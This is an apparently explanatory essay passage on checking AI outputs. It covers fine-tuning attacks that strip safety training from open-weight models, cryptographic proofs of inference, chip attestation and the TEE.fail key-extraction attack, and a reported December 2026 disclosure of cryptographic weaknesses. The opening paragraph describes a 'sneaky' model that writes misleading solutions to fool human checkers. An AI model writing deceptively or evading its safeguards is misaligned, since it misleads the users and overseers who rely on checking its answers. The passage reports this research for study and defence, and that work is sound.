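If a model starts giving fewer checkable answers, a sound program that checks its answers will reject more of them, and users can see the increase. Such a model is more dangerous when people check its answers by reading them. One set of weights can learn to write both clearly and misleadingly, as Kirchner and colleagues showed with the helpful and sneaky roles in their game.

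Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Research on whether safeguards survive retraining has mostly focused on refusals and dangerous knowledge. In early studies, the safeguards held up poorly. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model's weights were not public, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it.

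Developers then tried to train models to resist tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attackers during training and adjusted the weights so that the attackers would make little progress. They reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat defences of this kind. Like a learned checker, a defence that survives the attacks its designers tried may still fail against a different one.

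O'Brien and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

None of these studies tested legibility, and their best results may not carry over to it. A model that has never seen certain facts has to learn them from new data, which takes time and requires the attacker to have the data. But legibility is a way of writing, and the model can already write badly, so an attacker would not need to supply any missing facts.

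The closest evidence is discouraging. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became hard to read, although nobody intended this. An owner who trained a model to be more accurate might accidentally have the same effect. A direct test would take the prover from the game, fine-tune it only on final answers, and check every few hundred steps how well people judge its solutions. If legibility disappeared within a few hundred steps, users could rely on it only in a model whose weights nobody had changed.

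### Cryptographic proofs of inference

To know that nobody has changed the weights, a user of a remote service needs evidence about what ran on somebody else's computer. A cryptographic proof of inference (inference means running a trained model) provides this:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Finding different weights that fit the same commitment should be infeasible.
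2. The user sends a question, and the supplier returns the model's answer.
3. The supplier adds a proof that the answer results from running the committed weights on that question.
4. The user checks the proof, which takes far less computation than running the model and does not reveal the weights.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Proof systems verify this arithmetic with checks related to the earlier one that used a random column of zeros and ones, but they draw their random numbers from a range so large that a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. Other steps, such as taking exponentials, need separate techniques.

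The proof covers a slightly altered calculation, because the supplier first has to convert the model from the rounded decimals that graphics processors use to the whole numbers that proof systems work with. If the model picks its words at random, the proof must also fix how the model draws its random numbers. Otherwise the supplier could run the model many times and send the answer it liked best.

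The main drawback of proofs of inference is the computation the supplier needs to produce them. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes and produced a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A graphics processor can do the run in about a second, so the proof took several hundred times as long. Newer systems may be much faster, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave the proof slower than the run, and the leading models are far larger. For now, these proofs are therefore better suited to occasional audits than to checking every answer.

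### Reports signed by a chip

Hardware attestation requires much less computation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the chip loads a program and a model, it computes a fingerprint of them and signs a report containing it. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one they expected. The chip also keeps other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the protected memory.

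With attestation, the model runs at close to its normal speed because nobody has to prove each multiplication. Zhu and colleagues (2024) benchmarked confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper processors and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language model queries, and almost none for the largest models. Attestation can therefore cover models far too big for cryptographic proofs.

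Hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a report of what it ran, requires the user to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called *TEE.fail* that lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors. With such a key, an attacker can sign reports about computations that never happened. This is a serious problem when the user distrusts the company that runs the computers, since that company always has physical access. Outside inspectors or tamper-evident seals could help, though the user would then have to trust them as well.

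Both methods certify which computation ran, but not that its answer is right. If the model gets Bob's algebra question wrong, the supplier can still attach a valid proof that the model gave that answer. The methods also don't reveal tampering that happened before the supplier committed to the weights, because a model with a backdoor has a fingerprint like any other.

A valid record connects an earlier test to a later answer. If an auditor found that a model with a certain fingerprint was right on 95% of similar questions, the record shows Bob that the same model answered him, so he can give the 95% some weight. Without the record, the supplier could send its best model to the auditor and a cheaper one to Bob. If Bob has a sound checker for the answer itself, he needs the record only for other purposes, such as settling a bill or finding out who was responsible for a failure.

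### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

These records are only as strong as the cryptography behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

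Nobody outside the small group that knows the details can say whether the weaknesses affect attestation or proofs of inference. Attestation depends on digital signatures, and many chips sign with older methods based on elliptic curves. If a weakness let a supplier forge these signatures, the supplier could produce a valid-looking report for a model it never ran. Some proofs of inference also rely on elliptic curves, so a weakness in the curves might let an attacker prove false claims about a computation. Other proof systems rely only on hash functions, the methods used to make fingerprints, so a weakness in elliptic curves would not affect them.

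Breaking a signature method could also cast doubt on old records, because a signature does not show when it was made. An attacker who could forge signatures could create a report and date it to 2025. Suppliers can limit this risk by having an independent party timestamp their records now, using a method that the same break would not affect. They can also sign new records with a post-quantum method. Software can switch fairly easily, but replacing a signing key built into a chip may require replacing the chip.

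Direct checks of an answer depend much less on cryptography. Multiplying the factors of RSA-896 requires none, and neither does rechecking a Lean proof with a kernel. But anyone who downloads the kernel still relies on signatures or fingerprints to know it is genuine.
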